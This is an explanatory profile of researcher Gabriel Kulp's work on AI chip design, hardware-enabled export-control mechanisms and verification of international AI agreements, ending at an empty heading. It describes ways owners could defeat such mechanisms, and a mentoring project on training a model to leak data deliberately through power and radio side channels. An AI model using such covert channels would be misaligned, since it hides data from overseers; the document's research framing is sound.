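# Gabriel Kulp: work on AI chip governance and data center security

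## From chip design at Oregon State to RAND and Intelligence Security Laboratories

Gabriel Kulp is a computer scientist who works on the security and governance of AI hardware. He is executive director of Intelligence Security Laboratories (ISL), a nonprofit research organisation in Washington, D.C. Before that he was a fellow at RAND, the American policy research institute. He worked there on ways to build rules into AI chips and to check that countries keep agreements about AI, according to *Gabriel Kulp*, his mentor profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. All his papers have co-authors, which limits how much of the work can be credited to him alone.

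### Why chips attract regulators

An AI chip is a processor, usually a data center graphics processing unit (GPU), used to train and run large AI models. To train a model, developers use huge amounts of data to adjust its billions of internal numbers, called weights. Running the trained model to answer requests is called inference. Both training and inference take a lot of computing power, or compute.

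Chips are one of the few parts of AI that a government can regulate as physical objects. Weights, data and algorithms are information, so anyone with one copy can make another, but customs officers can inspect chips and auditors can count them. Very few firms can make advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of them and TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates most of those designs, so a rule that binds a handful of companies affects much of the world's supply. At RAND, the use of compute as an instrument of AI policy is a research area in its own right.

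A sales record shows who bought a chip, but not where it went afterwards or what it is computing now. Much of Kulp's work is about that missing information.

One way to supply it is a hardware-enabled mechanism (HEM), a function in or attached to the chip that reports or limits how the chip is used. For example, a chip might slow down when its licence runs out. HEMs depend on hardware security, the branch of computer security that protects physical devices and the secrets inside them. Protecting a HEM is harder than usual because the person most motivated to defeat it may be the chip's owner, who has physical access to the chip and plenty of time.

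Another way is to monitor the chip from outside. A working processor's current draw, heat and radio emissions vary with what it is computing. These unintended signals are called side channels, and attackers have long used them to steal secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) use them for inspection in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, identifying what kind of job a GPU is running from its power draw.

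### Oregon State and the FLAASH accelerator

Kulp trained as a computer scientist at Oregon State University. In December 2025, his MATS profile, *Gabriel Kulp*, listed a master's degree in computer science and a PhD in AI in progress. The later version, which gives his ISL title, lists the master's degree but not the PhD. The profiles don't show whether he completed the PhD or why the later one omits it.

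His most detailed work from this period is a chip design. In *FLAASH*, Kulp, Ensinger and Chen (2024) propose an accelerator, a circuit specialised for one operation, in this case sparse tensor contraction.

A tensor is a grid of numbers with any number of dimensions. A list has one dimension and a table (a matrix) has two; a colour image has three. Contraction generalises the multiplication of matrices, in which each entry of the result is a dot product, a row of one matrix multiplied term by term with a column of the other and then summed:

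C(i,k) = Σⱼ A(i,j) × B(j,k)

In tensors with more dimensions, the rows and columns become "fibers", lines of numbers running along one dimension, and the calculation is still a large set of dot products. One of the paper's test cases contracts a 7 × 7 × 512 tensor with a 7 × 512 matrix. The tensor has 49 fibers of length 512 and the matrix has seven, so the contraction takes 49 × 7 = 343 dot products.

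Sparse means most of the numbers are zero. If 5% of the tensor's entries and half of the matrix's entries are nonzero, two nonzero numbers line up at only about 13 of the 512 positions in an average dot product. The other 499 or so multiplications are wasted. Skipping them is easy in principle but awkward on a GPU, because the work becomes uneven. One fiber may hold 10,000 nonzero values and the next only two. A GPU runs its processing elements in groups that share instructions, so those that finish early sit idle until the slowest is done.

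The FLAASH design avoids this by letting every element work at its own pace:

1. The memory stores only the nonzero values, each with its position along the fiber.
2. A job generator pairs every fiber of one tensor with every fiber of the other. Each pair is one job, and the jobs go into a central queue.
3. The queue hands jobs to many small circuits, the sparse dot product engines, as they become free.
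4. An engine reads its two fibers in order and compares positions. If the positions match, it multiplies the two values and adds the product to a running total. If they differ, it discards the entry with the lower position and looks at the next one.
5. The finished total waits in a small buffer until the memory can accept it, and in the meantime the engine starts its next job.

Suppose one fiber has nonzero values at positions 2, 7 and 9, and the other at 7 and 8. The engine skips position 2, multiplies the two values at position 7, and finds no further match. It never processes the zeros.

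Kulp and his co-authors wrote the design in Verilog, a language for describing circuits, and simulated it rather than fabricating a chip. The simulation assumed a clock speed of 1 GHz and used eight engines, which with their supporting circuits would take up 0.75 square millimetres in Intel's 16-nanometre process. For comparison, they ran two widely used machine learning libraries, PyTorch and TensorFlow, on an eight-core Intel processor. They also timed a fully connected layer, the standard neural network component that a tensor contraction can replace. They reported the following average speedups.

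| Input tensor | Against fully connected layer | Against PyTorch contraction | Against TensorFlow contraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 × 1024 | 23.1× | 24.5× | 24.8× |
| 7 × 7 × 512 | 85.3× | 5.26× | 4.27× |
| 10 × 10 × 100 | 218× | 10.3× | 8.16× |

The large numbers in the first column compare two different calculations. In the 7 × 7 × 512 case, a fully connected layer with the same inputs and outputs needs about 8.6 million weights, and the contraction needs 3,584. Changing the calculation alone cut the time from 839 microseconds to about 52 in PyTorch, and FLAASH then cut it to 9.8. The circuit's own contribution is therefore the four- to twenty-five-fold gain over a general-purpose processor in the other two columns. The timings leave out copying data into and out of memory, and the paper has no timing against a GPU or against ExTensor, an earlier accelerator that it acknowledges as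 similar. It claims novelty for FLAASH's modularity, which would let a designer swap in a different storage format or scheduling rule and keep the rest.

In other simulations, the team made the tensor seven times larger while holding the number of nonzero values constant. The contraction time hardly changed, which was the goal of the design. Adding engines beyond 32 brought little improvement, even with 10% of entries nonzero, because the dispatcher serves the engines in turn and an engine that finishes a short job has to wait for its next turn.

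FLAASH is useful background, although it does not discuss governance. Kulp had to work through details such as die area, memory access and scheduling, and the success of proposals to put new functions on AI chips depends on such details.

### Swift and Groundhog

*Swift* (Ensinger, Kulp and colleagues, 2024) covers the same calculation in software, for fields such as quantum computing, physics and chemistry. Its algorithm ran 2 to 20 times as fast as the best existing program, depending on the test case.

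The third early paper, *Groundhog* (2025), by Kashinath, Agarwala and colleagues including Kulp, was published by the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference. It aims to protect threshold cryptosystems, which divide a secret key among several devices so that a certain number of them, the threshold, must cooperate to sign or decrypt anything. An attacker who breaks into one device after another will eventually reach the threshold. Groundhog reboots the devices in rotation, returning each to a clean state before the attacker can collect enough of them. The average attack took 480 seconds in data from a US defence research programme, while a Raspberry Pi, a cheap small computer, rebooted in about 25 seconds. The team measured a performance loss below 7%. The method does not protect against malware that survives a reboot.

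Groundhog relies on a timer that an intruder cannot switch off even after taking over the device's software. HEMs similarly need a small piece of hardware that keeps working even if whoever controls the machine wants it to stop. Unlike Groundhog's timer, which serves the device's owner, a HEM may have to work against the owner.

The Kulp named on these papers is the RAND fellow. All three papers give the same Oregon State e-mail address for Kulp, and a footnote in *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text* (Nuriyev and Kulp, 2026) lists Kulp's affiliation as Oregon State during the research and RAND at the time of publication.

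### RAND and the move to a laboratory

Kulp's policy work overlapped with his work on accelerators. His first RAND paper, on HEMs and export controls, came out in January 2024, the same year as FLAASH. He was a Technology and Security Policy Fellow at RAND. The fellowship is part of RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology (RAND CAST), which builds on the work of an earlier Technology and Security Policy Center.

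None of his profiles explains how or why he came to AI governance. The dates overlap, so he did not finish one career and then begin another.

In December 2025, a MATS page described Kulp as starting hands-on work on prototypes of secure computing infrastructure. In a note to applicants on that page, he wrote that a new nonprofit, spun out of RAND and still working closely with it, would support "more-physical projects which RAND procurement is not a good fit for". He was keeping his RAND affiliation and expected that he might add another. The note does not name the nonprofit, but ISL, which he went on to run, fits the description.

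Kulp moved gradually from RAND to ISL. In early 2026, his publication with Nuriyev listed him as an adjunct fellow at RAND. By the middle of the year, MATS listed him as executive director of ISL and described his RAND position as past. His paper with Gargiulo that September listed ISL as his only affiliation.

Intelligence Security Laboratories (ISL) is a US tax-exempt charity, or 501(c)(3), funded by philanthropy. Its short public description names no donors. ISL says it aims to build secure infrastructure for "transformative AI", using an approach "closer to avionics or reactor control than enterprise software". Engineers in those two fields assume that parts will fail and design systems to stay safe when they do, while business software mostly relies on patching flaws after someone finds them. ISL's aim makes sense for a data center holding valuable model weights, because a patch is of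 little use after the weights are stolen. Whether ISL can achieve it remains open, since its published work so far consists of measurements rather than a finished secure system.

### Mentoring and collaborators

Kulp also trains other researchers through MATS, which matches fellows with mentors for a period of full-time research. His group looks for ways information leaks out of a GPU. He offered to work with fellows for two to four hours a week, plus a one-hour check-in. The fellows get remote access to a data center GPU with an oscilloscope on its power supply and an electromagnetic probe near the chip. They can read these sensors from the same programming notebook that runs the AI model, so they can easily match a blip in the signal to a line of code.

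Applicants must know what voltage and current are, and must have trained or fine-tuned a small language model and written a research paper, even if only for a class. They do not need hardware experience. Suggested projects include recovering a user's prompt or a model's weights from physical signals, and training a model to leak data through those signals deliberately, which would turn a side channel into a covert channel. Fellows can also work on countermeasures. Nuriyev and Kulp thank MATS and SPAR, another mentoring programme, for supporting their paper.

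His policy collaborators come from both places where he worked. Vincent Immler is an assistant professor at Oregon State who studies attacks on hardware and defences against them. According to Oregon State University's *Vincent Immler*, he was previously a cryptanalysis expert at a German agency that serves police and intelligence services, and in 2018 he won a best-paper award for an anti-tamper envelope, a protective wrapping for electronics. That experience is directly relevant to chips whose owners may want to open them. Immler and Kulp both co-wrote a 2025 workshop paper on HEMs led by Aidan O'Gara. Mauricio Baker led the other 2025 paper, a long RAND study of how countries could verify an agreement on AI, with Kulp as second author.

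Lennart Heim, who led RAND's compute team, co-authored Baker's study and the earlier January 2024 paper on export controls. Kulp is the first author of the January 2024 paper, and Daniel Gonzales, a senior scientist with a doctorate in theoretical physics, is the second. RAND's page *Daniel Gonzales* lists his subjects as including the AI chip supply chain and mechanisms for locating and controlling the chips.

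## Design studies: AI chips that enforce export rules

*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (January 2024), Kulp's first RAND paper, considers whether the United States could sell powerful AI chips more freely if the chips enforced limits on their own use. He wrote it with RAND colleagues Daniel Gonzales, Everett Smith, Lennart Heim, Prateek Puri, Michael Vermeer and Zev Winkelman. According to RAND's summary, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, the 81-page working paper introduces hardware-enabled governance mechanisms (HEMs), discusses two of them, and analyses how an attacker might break them and what might stop the attack.

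One is offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it holds a valid licence. The other is the fixed set, in which a chip can exchange data at high speed only with a preset group of other chips. The paper is an engineering analysis without a prototype test, so its case depends on whether security features that work elsewhere would also work against a chip's owner.

### What 3A090 and 4A090 cover

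The paper's subtitle refers to "technical solutions to exempt items" that fall under 3A090 and 4A090, two entries in the US Commerce Department's list of goods whose export may need government permission. Broadly, 3A090 covers advanced chips and 4A090 covers computers that contain them.

The main test for a chip is its "total processing performance", which the law firm Baker McKenzie describes as an objective criterion that exporters can calculate:

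total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

Under the October 2023 version of the rules, a score of 4,800 or more puts a chip in the top tier of 3A090. A score of 1,600 is enough if the chip packs that performance into a small area. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, can do 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992 and falls just inside the top tier.

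The export controls date from October 2022. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the Commerce Department agency that runs them, they were meant to restrict the ability of China and other "countries of concern" to obtain chips above set performance thresholds. The government is concerned about how buyers will use the chips, but the thresholds are based only on chip performance. They can't distinguish between a hospital and a weapons laboratory in the same country buying the same chip.

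When the Bureau of Industry and Security revised its export controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it also asked for public comments. According to Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, the agency wanted proposals for technical mechanisms that could support the rules. An exemption from the controls would be a natural reward for building such a mechanism. Chip companies would gain customers they could not otherwise serve, and the government would keep some control over the chips after the sale.

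Exemption is also the most demanding use of a HEM, because once the government has lifted its restrictions, no safeguard remains if someone breaks the HEM. The restrictions would still apply if the government had only added the HEM to chips it already restricted. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that governments might need extremely high confidence before rolling back export controls. They think a more realistic benefit is that governments would have less reason to extend the controls to more countries.

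### Offline licensing

The licence here is a small computer file that unlocks a chip, not an export licence, which is the government's permission to ship it. RAND's paper and a think-tank report from the same month, CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), both outlined the idea. Petrie then worked out a minimal version that a manufacturer could install as firmware, the low-level software stored on a device. Petrie thanks Kulp for advice, but the details below are Petrie's unless credited to RAND.

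The scheme relies on digital signatures. A regulator keeps a secret number, the private key, and uses it to sign each licence. The chip's firmware contains a matching public key, which can check a signature but can't produce one. The chip also needs an ID that the owner can't change, and a secure record of the licences it has already used. Each licence contains the ID of one chip, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. The chip then does the following:

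1. At start-up, it checks that the manufacturer signed its firmware.
2. It looks for a licence with a valid signature, the right chip ID and a higher number than any licence it has used before.
3. If it finds one, it records the number as used and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip runs.
5. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If there is none, it displays an error message and does no more computing until the owner supplies one.

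None of this requires a network connection. The owner of an isolated data center could e-mail a list of chip IDs to the regulator and carry the licences in by hand.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which last 625,000 seconds, or a little over a week, on a chip running at 1.6 billion cycles per second. If the chip also performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the peak 16-bit rate of Nvidia's H100, one licence covers at most 6.25 × 10²⁰ operations. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A training run of that size would need at least 160,000 licences, or eight per chip over about two months on 20,000 chips. A regulator could stop the run partway through by declining to issue more licences.

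The meter counts time in use, whatever the chip is doing, so a week of weather forecasting counts the same as a week of training. Petrie chose clock cycles because the aim was to switch chips on or off, not to restrict particular uses. RAND's paper and the CNAS report had identified several other possible measures of usage.

Making the record of used licences more secure makes the chip less convenient to use. An owner who can rewrite the record can use one licence forever. The safest place for it is a bank of microscopic fuses, which the chip can blow but nobody can restore. However, a chip may have only tens or hundreds of fuses to spare. Suppose there are 50, each licence uses one, and the chip should last five years. Each licence must then cover at least five weeks, so a chip could keep running for up to five weeks after the regulator decided to cut it off. Honest owners would also lose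 the rest of a licence if they switched off a chip partway through it, a problem Petrie credits the RAND team with pointing out.

Petrie also describes an alternative that needs no stored record. At start-up, the chip generates a request containing a random number, and the regulator signs that request. An old approval won't work because it contains the wrong number. The drawback is that the owner needs a new approval from the regulator every time the chip restarts.

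Offline licensing is mainly a defence against thieves and smugglers. A stolen chip stops working when its allowance runs out. A smuggler has to keep applying for licences under false pretences, and if an inspector finds chips missing from the building where they should be, the regulator can stop renewing their licences. Owners who want to cheat have more options, which Petrie describes.

| Attack | Defence | Weakness that remains |
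|---|---|---|
| Install altered or outdated firmware | The chip runs only signed firmware above a minimum version | A flawed release keeps working on any chip that has not moved past it |
| Use one licence on many chips | Each licence names a single chip | The defence fails if owners can change the ID |
| Interfere with the meter | Several meters check one another, and a mismatch cancels the allowance | Physical tampering is hard to rule out |
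| Steal the regulator's private key | Several regulators must sign each licence | A thief with enough keys can still issue licences |
| Stockpile licences | Owners prove they have used old licences before getting new ones | Owners can still run on whatever they hold |

The cross-checking meters come from RAND's paper. Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 already has the most important features on this list, including signed firmware and protection against outdated versions. Petrie therefore estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six months, and that manufacturers could deploy it within a year. Petrie made these rough estimates without access to the chips' internal designs.

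Petrie expected a licence check to be simpler than the limit on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia put in some gaming cards in 2021, because the check does not have to recognise what kind of work the chip is doing. But the mining limit is not an encouraging precedent, because within weeks of introducing it, Nvidia accidentally published a driver that removed it.

### The fixed set

O'Gara and colleagues credit RAND's 2024 paper with introducing the fixed set. The fixed set relies on the fact that training a large model takes many chips that constantly exchange data, while a chip answering users' questions sends very little to the outside world.

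Developers often divide up training by giving each group of chips its own copy of the model and a different share of the data. After every step, the groups average their corrections to the weights, called gradients, so that the copies stay identical. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights and each correction takes two bytes. The groups must then exchange about 200 gigabytes per step. Over a link that carries 400 gigabytes per second, the exchange takes half a second, which adds about 14 hours over 100,000 steps. Over a link that carries one gigabyte per second, the exchange takes 200 seconds, which adds 231 days over the same number of steps. A chatbot's reply is only a few kilobytes, so the slow link would not noticeably delay it.

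The manufacturer makes a fixed set by assembling chips into a pod and authorising each chip to connect at high speed only with others in its pod. The pod's connection to the outside is deliberately slow. A root of trust, a small protected component that the rest of the system relies on for security checks, authenticates the connections. If the chips detect altered firmware or an extra chip, they stop working.

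Unlike offline licensing, the basic design doesn't need a regulator to keep renewing anything after the sale. It also has a different target, a buyer who is allowed some computing power but not a supercomputer. The fixed set is meant to stop that buyer from joining many pods together to train a large model. It doesn't stop a thief from using a whole stolen pod.

Chips in large clusters break regularly, and a pod that rejects every new chip will also reject legitimate replacements. O'Gara and colleagues list secure replacement as an open question, along with the right size for a pod and the right speed for its outside connection.

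They also describe a looser version, the adjustable cap. Each chip has a cryptographic ID and checks the IDs of the chips it connects to, and a regulator can raise or lower the maximum number of chips it may connect to. Encryption could enforce the cap, because chips without the right keys couldn't read one another's data. The H100 already has circuits that encrypt traffic between it and the server's main processor. The faster links between GPUs would probably need similar circuits, and manufacturers have a commercial reason to add them, since encrypted links also make it harder to steal model weights.

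An attacker may be able to defeat either version of the connection limit by compromising a few chips and using them as bridges that carry the averaged gradients from one pod to the next, whereas defeating offline licensing normally requires dealing with every chip. An attacker could also route data through the server's main processor, though this would be somewhat slower.

Changes in training methods may be a bigger threat, and they require no tampering. Researchers are developing ways to train a model across distant sites that exchange data less often. In the example above, if the pods exchanged gradients once every 500 steps, the slow link would add 11 hours instead of 231 days, so the limit would have almost no effect. Such methods can reduce performance somewhat, so the threat depends on how good they become. O'Gara and colleagues expect decentralised training to weaken limits on connections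 much more than it weakens licensing.

### Tampering, misuse and the comparison with digital rights management

Chris Rohlf (2024) responded to both the RAND and CNAS papers in an essay that April. He considers a HEM conceptually very similar to digital rights management (DRM), the technology that film and game companies use to stop customers from copying what they buy. In both cases, a company sells a device and then tries to restrict how the buyer uses it, so the likely attacker is the owner.

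Rohlf expects an adversary to find and exploit any flaw in a HEM. Software protections are cheap and flexible, but they tend to have the same kinds of bugs as other software, and a government could steal the source code or compromise the engineers who write it. Hardware protections are stronger, but they take up chip space that could otherwise be used for computing. They are also vulnerable to physical attacks that a government with plenty of chips to practise on could probably carry out. The CNAS report mentions the iPhone's Secure Enclave, a protected processor that has largely withstood attack. Rohlf replies that breaking export controls is worth far more than breaking into an iPhone, so attackers would invest far more.

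The comparison with DRM is fair about the attacker's position but less so about the consequences of a successful attack. Someone who cracks the protection on a film can give copies to the whole world. Someone who cracks one chip has one chip. What matters is how much it costs to crack the next one, and the total cost of an attack on *n* chips is roughly

total cost = cost of finding the method + *n* × cost of applying it to each chip

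In a hypothetical example, a firmware flaw that costs $20 million to find and nothing to apply would unlock 10,000 chips for $2,000 each. A physical attack that costs $1 million to develop and $20,000 per chip to carry out would cost $201 million for the same 10,000 chips, and many buyers would find it easier to rent computing power or buy other chips.

Rohlf and the RAND team agree about this more than the DRM comparison suggests. Rohlf says the cost of an attack must rise at least in proportion to the number of chips. The RAND paper, as Petrie cites it, prioritizes stopping attacks that could spread cheaply across thousands of chips. They differ on whether engineers can meet that standard. Petrie concedes that firmware alone would not stop physical attacks and hopes only that those attacks would be expensive and unreliable at scale.

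*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a later design meant to make each chip harder to attack. It spreads thousands of separate security blocks through each chip, and each block checks the licence for itself, so disabling one is not enough. The blocks use standard circuit components, so existing factories should be able to make them. This design answers Rohlf better than the 2024 version, at least on physical attacks, but manufacturers can't add it to chips they have already sold.

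Tamper-proofing cannot fix the coverage problem Rohlf raises. If only some powerful chips have HEMs, an adversary will use the others. Petrie suggests making firmware updates a condition of the warranty or of easy approval for future purchases, which might reach many of the chips already sold but would not affect chips that China designs and makes itself.

A HEM that works perfectly could still be abused. Whoever issues licences can also withhold them, and a foreign buyer may reasonably wonder whether a future US government would shut down the buyer's data centers in a trade dispute. Petrie would leave licensing decisions to regulators because chip manufacturers might have conflicts of interest, and suggests requiring signatures from several regulators. O'Gara and colleagues warn that careless designs could expose trade secrets and help governments spy on their citizens.

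RAND held a workshop that discussed these risks. Its proceedings, *Insights from a Workshop on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, report that no single mechanism can enforce rules about end use, meaning what a buyer does with a chip. Participants considered narrow mechanisms more feasible and thought broad ones posed greater security and misuse risks. These are expert opinions, not test results, but the two designs support them. A meter shows how long a chip has run and a fixed set limits how many chips can work together, but neither can distinguish a model for medical research from one for a weapon. A mechanism that could would have to inspect the owner's code and data, which would give an attacker or an abusive government much more to exploit.

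### From design to export policy

The CNAS report, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, came out ten days before RAND's. It starts from a similar complaint, that export controls can work on their own only if they are so broad that they damage American chip companies and encourage other countries to build supply chains without them. RAND's paper concentrates on threats and protections, while CNAS gives more attention to what the government should do. The report's co-publisher, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists the recommendations on its page *Secure, Governable Chips*. They include a group led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology to coordinate policy across agencies, and advance market commitments, in which the government promises chip companies a market for more secure chips before they develop them.

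Later proposals kept the idea of trading security features for lighter export rules. In December 2024, CNAS proposed that the Commerce Department define a set of features that would spare a chip from new export restrictions. This is more modest than the exemption in RAND's subtitle because existing restrictions would stay in place. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook, names fixed sets and offline licensing as possible ways to enforce export rules.

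The export rules have changed several times. In December 2024, the Commerce Department extended 3A090 to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*, the same package clarified that software licence keys fall under the same controls as the hardware they go with. This might affect HEMs, although the clarification was not about them. If it covered the files that unlock a chip, sending a new licence to a chip abroad could itself count as a controlled export.

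The Biden administration's last major step, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have put complex licensing requirements on AI chip exports to all but 18 close allies. The Trump administration rescinded it but left 3A090 and 4A090 on the control list. At the end of 2025, ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, was still calling for a clear and consistent strategy in *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership*. Chip companies need several years to add a new security feature to hardware, so frequent rule changes make it risky to design a chip around an exemption.

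## Workshops and frameworks: checking compliance with AI rules

In 2025, Kulp's published work moved from export controls to verification, which means checking that parties are following an AI rule or agreement. Rival countries with an agreement need credible evidence about each other's data centers, but they don't want to hand over their models to provide it.

Kulp co-wrote two works on checking compliance with AI rules. The first, a May 2025 paper, grew out of an August 2024 workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. It is a research agenda and has no experiments. Aidan O'Gara, Kulp and Will Hodgkins are equal first authors, and Kulp says in a footnote that the views are his own and not RAND's. The second, a July 2025 RAND study, considers hardware in combination with inspectors, informants and spies.

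### What a chip can report about its work

O'Gara and colleagues want chips to produce reports that outsiders can trust without seeing the owner's code or data. Like offline licensing, this relies on digital signatures, but here the chip does the signing. A meter on the chip keeps a count, such as the number of clock cycles, and the chip signs the total with its own private key. Outsiders can then confirm which chip the total came from and that nobody changed it on the way.

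A signed count of operations could show whether a training run had passed a legal reporting threshold. With more measurements, a classifier could estimate whether the chip was training a model, running one or doing something unrelated to AI. The most ambitious reports would cover the content of the work, such as whether a developer left out a prohibited dataset or ran a required safety test. These reports need a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the chip where a program can run without the machine's owner reading or changing it. The auditor's test runs on the developer's model inside this area, and only the result leaves it.

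Owners could cheat by tampering with the meter, or by adding irrelevant calculations to a training run until the classifier misclassifies it. They could also split the run between data centers, so that each report is accurate but looks harmless. Reports about content are also difficult because a large training run uses thousands of chips and only some of them handle the training data directly, so auditors would have to combine evidence from many protected areas.

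Inspectors therefore also need to know which chips were working together. Otherwise, a developer could report honestly on 5,000 chips and leave out another 15,000 that were training the same model. Verifying the cluster's configuration is difficult. Management software can list every chip, but the owner runs it and can easily manipulate it. Network switches are harder to alter, but each one detects only the devices directly connected to it. Encrypted links, which could enforce a cap on the number of connected chips, would also help verify the configuration, because whoever issues the keys knows which chips can exchange data.

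### Locating a chip by signal delay

Location verification is a way for a chip's owner to prove roughly where the chip is. It relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. A landmark server, whose position the regulator knows, sends the chip a random message. The chip signs the message and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Since the signal has to travel both ways,

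maximum distance = 300 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a buyer says a chip is in Singapore, and a landmark server there gets a reply after 4 milliseconds. The chip can be at most 600 km away. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take more than 17 milliseconds even in a straight line, and the regulator can rule it out. If the reply had taken 20 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 km away, so it could be in either city.

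Replies are often slow even when the owner is honest, because internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues, and light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Using several landmark servers narrows down the chip's location, because the chip must be within the maximum distance of every one.

An owner can easily delay a reply, but that only makes the chip's location less certain, and the regulator can treat an uncertain location as a failed check. Speeding up a reply is harder. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a smuggler could rent a private fibre line or use a satellite link to avoid the usual detours. This could fool a regulator who estimates distance from typical internet speeds, but not one who uses the speed of light. The speed-of-light method is stricter, so it will fail more honest owners, especially near borders. A reply proves that a chip is within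 100 km of a server only if it arrives in under 0.67 milliseconds, including the time the chip takes to sign it. For honest owners who fail the check, O'Gara and colleagues suggest satellite systems, which may be more accurate but would probably require an antenna.

The location check fails if the owner can extract the chip's private key. A second machine in Singapore could then use the key to answer the messages while the original chip worked in Shenzhen. Attackers could also overload the landmark servers or interfere with their clocks. Some secure data centers are deliberately cut off from the internet, and O'Gara and colleagues leave open how chips in those centers would take part.

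### Tampering, privacy and lead time

All these reports depend on protecting secrets inside a chip that the owner possesses. Much of the research on tamper protection concerns smart cards and other low-power devices. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, so a sealed enclosure has to let the heat out without giving an attacker a way in. One option is to surround the chip with a mesh that detects intrusion, an area in which co-author Vincent Immler has worked. Another is to derive a secret key from tiny manufacturing variations in the enclosure itself, so that cutting it open destroys the key even when the power is off. The paper also considers coating the chip with nanothermite, a reactive powder that would burn its circuits.

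Such defences would have to be very reliable. If each chip's enclosure gave a false alarm once every ten years, a cluster of 20,000 chips would have more than five false alarms a day.

Similar privacy concerns arose over the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s with a back door that would let government agencies access voice messages. Concerns about privacy and security flaws kept it from wide use. To avoid repeating this, O'Gara and colleagues propose monitoring only the highest-risk hardware and sharing narrowly defined data with the owner's knowledge. They also suggest that chips could reject any change to a mechanism unless several countries had approved it. They worry that leaks could also harm safety, because a developer who learns of a rival's breakthrough may speed up and take less care.

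The authors think the extra cost may be a small part of the price of an already expensive chip. Time is a bigger problem, because a redesign takes years and manufacturers will keep selling chips without the mechanisms in the meantime. They therefore favour methods that work on existing chips.

These long lead times are also the authors' main reason for starting research now. Nobody knows what rules governments will want in several years, and by the time they decide, it may be too late to develop the hardware. The authors want to build tools that governments and developers "can choose to use (or not use)". This is a good argument for research but a weaker one for installing every resulting mechanism, because a government could abuse an off-switch. Functions that only report information carry less of this risk.

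### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., July 2025) starts from the hardest case, a government determined to cheat. It draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews. Mauricio Baker conducted the interviews, developed the framework and wrote most of the text. Kulp worked mainly on the hardware mechanisms and how to implement them securely. The other co-authors are Oliver Marks, Miles Brundage and Lennart Heim. The paper covers only large-scale work, defined as thousands of high-end chips running for several months.

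Each country would first declare its large clusters and what it used them for. Inspectors would then have to establish four things:

1. The declared work happened as described.
2. It complied with the rules.
3. The declared clusters did no other large jobs.
4. The country has no hidden clusters.

A country that wants to cheat will choose whichever of these the inspectors are worst at checking. If inspectors have a 90% chance of catching a violation of the first three but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden cluster, they have about a 20% chance of catching a careful cheat.

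The study proposes several layers of verification. Each layer is a set of methods that covers all four points, so if one layer fails, another may still detect the violation. For example, if three layers each had a 60% chance of detecting a violation and failed independently, the violation would escape all three 6.4% of the time (0.4³). In practice, some failures would be related. But the layers can also protect one another, since a country that wants to sabotage its chips needs engineers to do it, and one of those engineers might reveal the sabotage.

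Three of the six layers use hardware, and one of these relies on security features in the AI chips. The chips would run only approved system software, which would record each job and sign a certificate linking the finished model to the code and data that produced it. This layer gives the most complete view but is also the hardest to secure, because the country under inspection may control both the chips' manufacture and the building they are in. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel and AMD security technologies of this kind. Software updates usually can't fix hardware flaws, and the study estimates that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

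Network taps avoid some of these problems because they are separate devices that both sides can examine. They would copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, and inspectors would check that it matched the declared work. However, some of the fastest connections are in the same package as the chips, so tapping all the traffic would require manufacturers to redesign that hardware. If the traffic is encrypted, inspectors would also need the keys.

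The third hardware layer uses analog sensors, which measure quantities such as power draw to estimate how much computing took place. Inspectors would also rerun random parts of the declared work on computers they trust and compare the results. Smaller undeclared jobs could fall within the sensors' margin of error and go undetected, and a developer might be able to forge training records that pass the rerun.

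The other three layers rely on people. Whistleblower programs would let employees see some of their employer's declarations, meet inspectors regularly and perhaps earn rewards for reporting violations. Many people might be able to report violations, since OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for inconsistent answers, although some people lie convincingly. Finally, national intelligence agencies could look for violations without the other country's cooperation, but third countries would struggle to check their findings.

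These methods need little new technology, so governments could start with them. Their effectiveness is uncertain, because a government could restrict a violation to a small, closely watched team. As AI takes over more research and engineering work, fewer people may know enough to report anything.

The hardware layers need much more research. Inspectors need a way to check that a finished chip's circuits match its published design. They also need to recognise undeclared work in intercepted traffic, detect forged training records and predict how much power a given job should use. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot projects, then attacks by expert security teams, and only then mass production.

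They also ask for safeguards, since a device that checks compliance could be used for spying or sabotage. Both sides should agree on the designs of taps and sensors and take apart random samples. Several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. To protect models, inspectors could supply and secure the computers used to test the models, while the inspected country controlled what information left the room, which might be only a pass or a fail. The authors decline to recommend better lie detectors, which would make interviews more useful but be easy to abuse.

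### How the framework compares with later work

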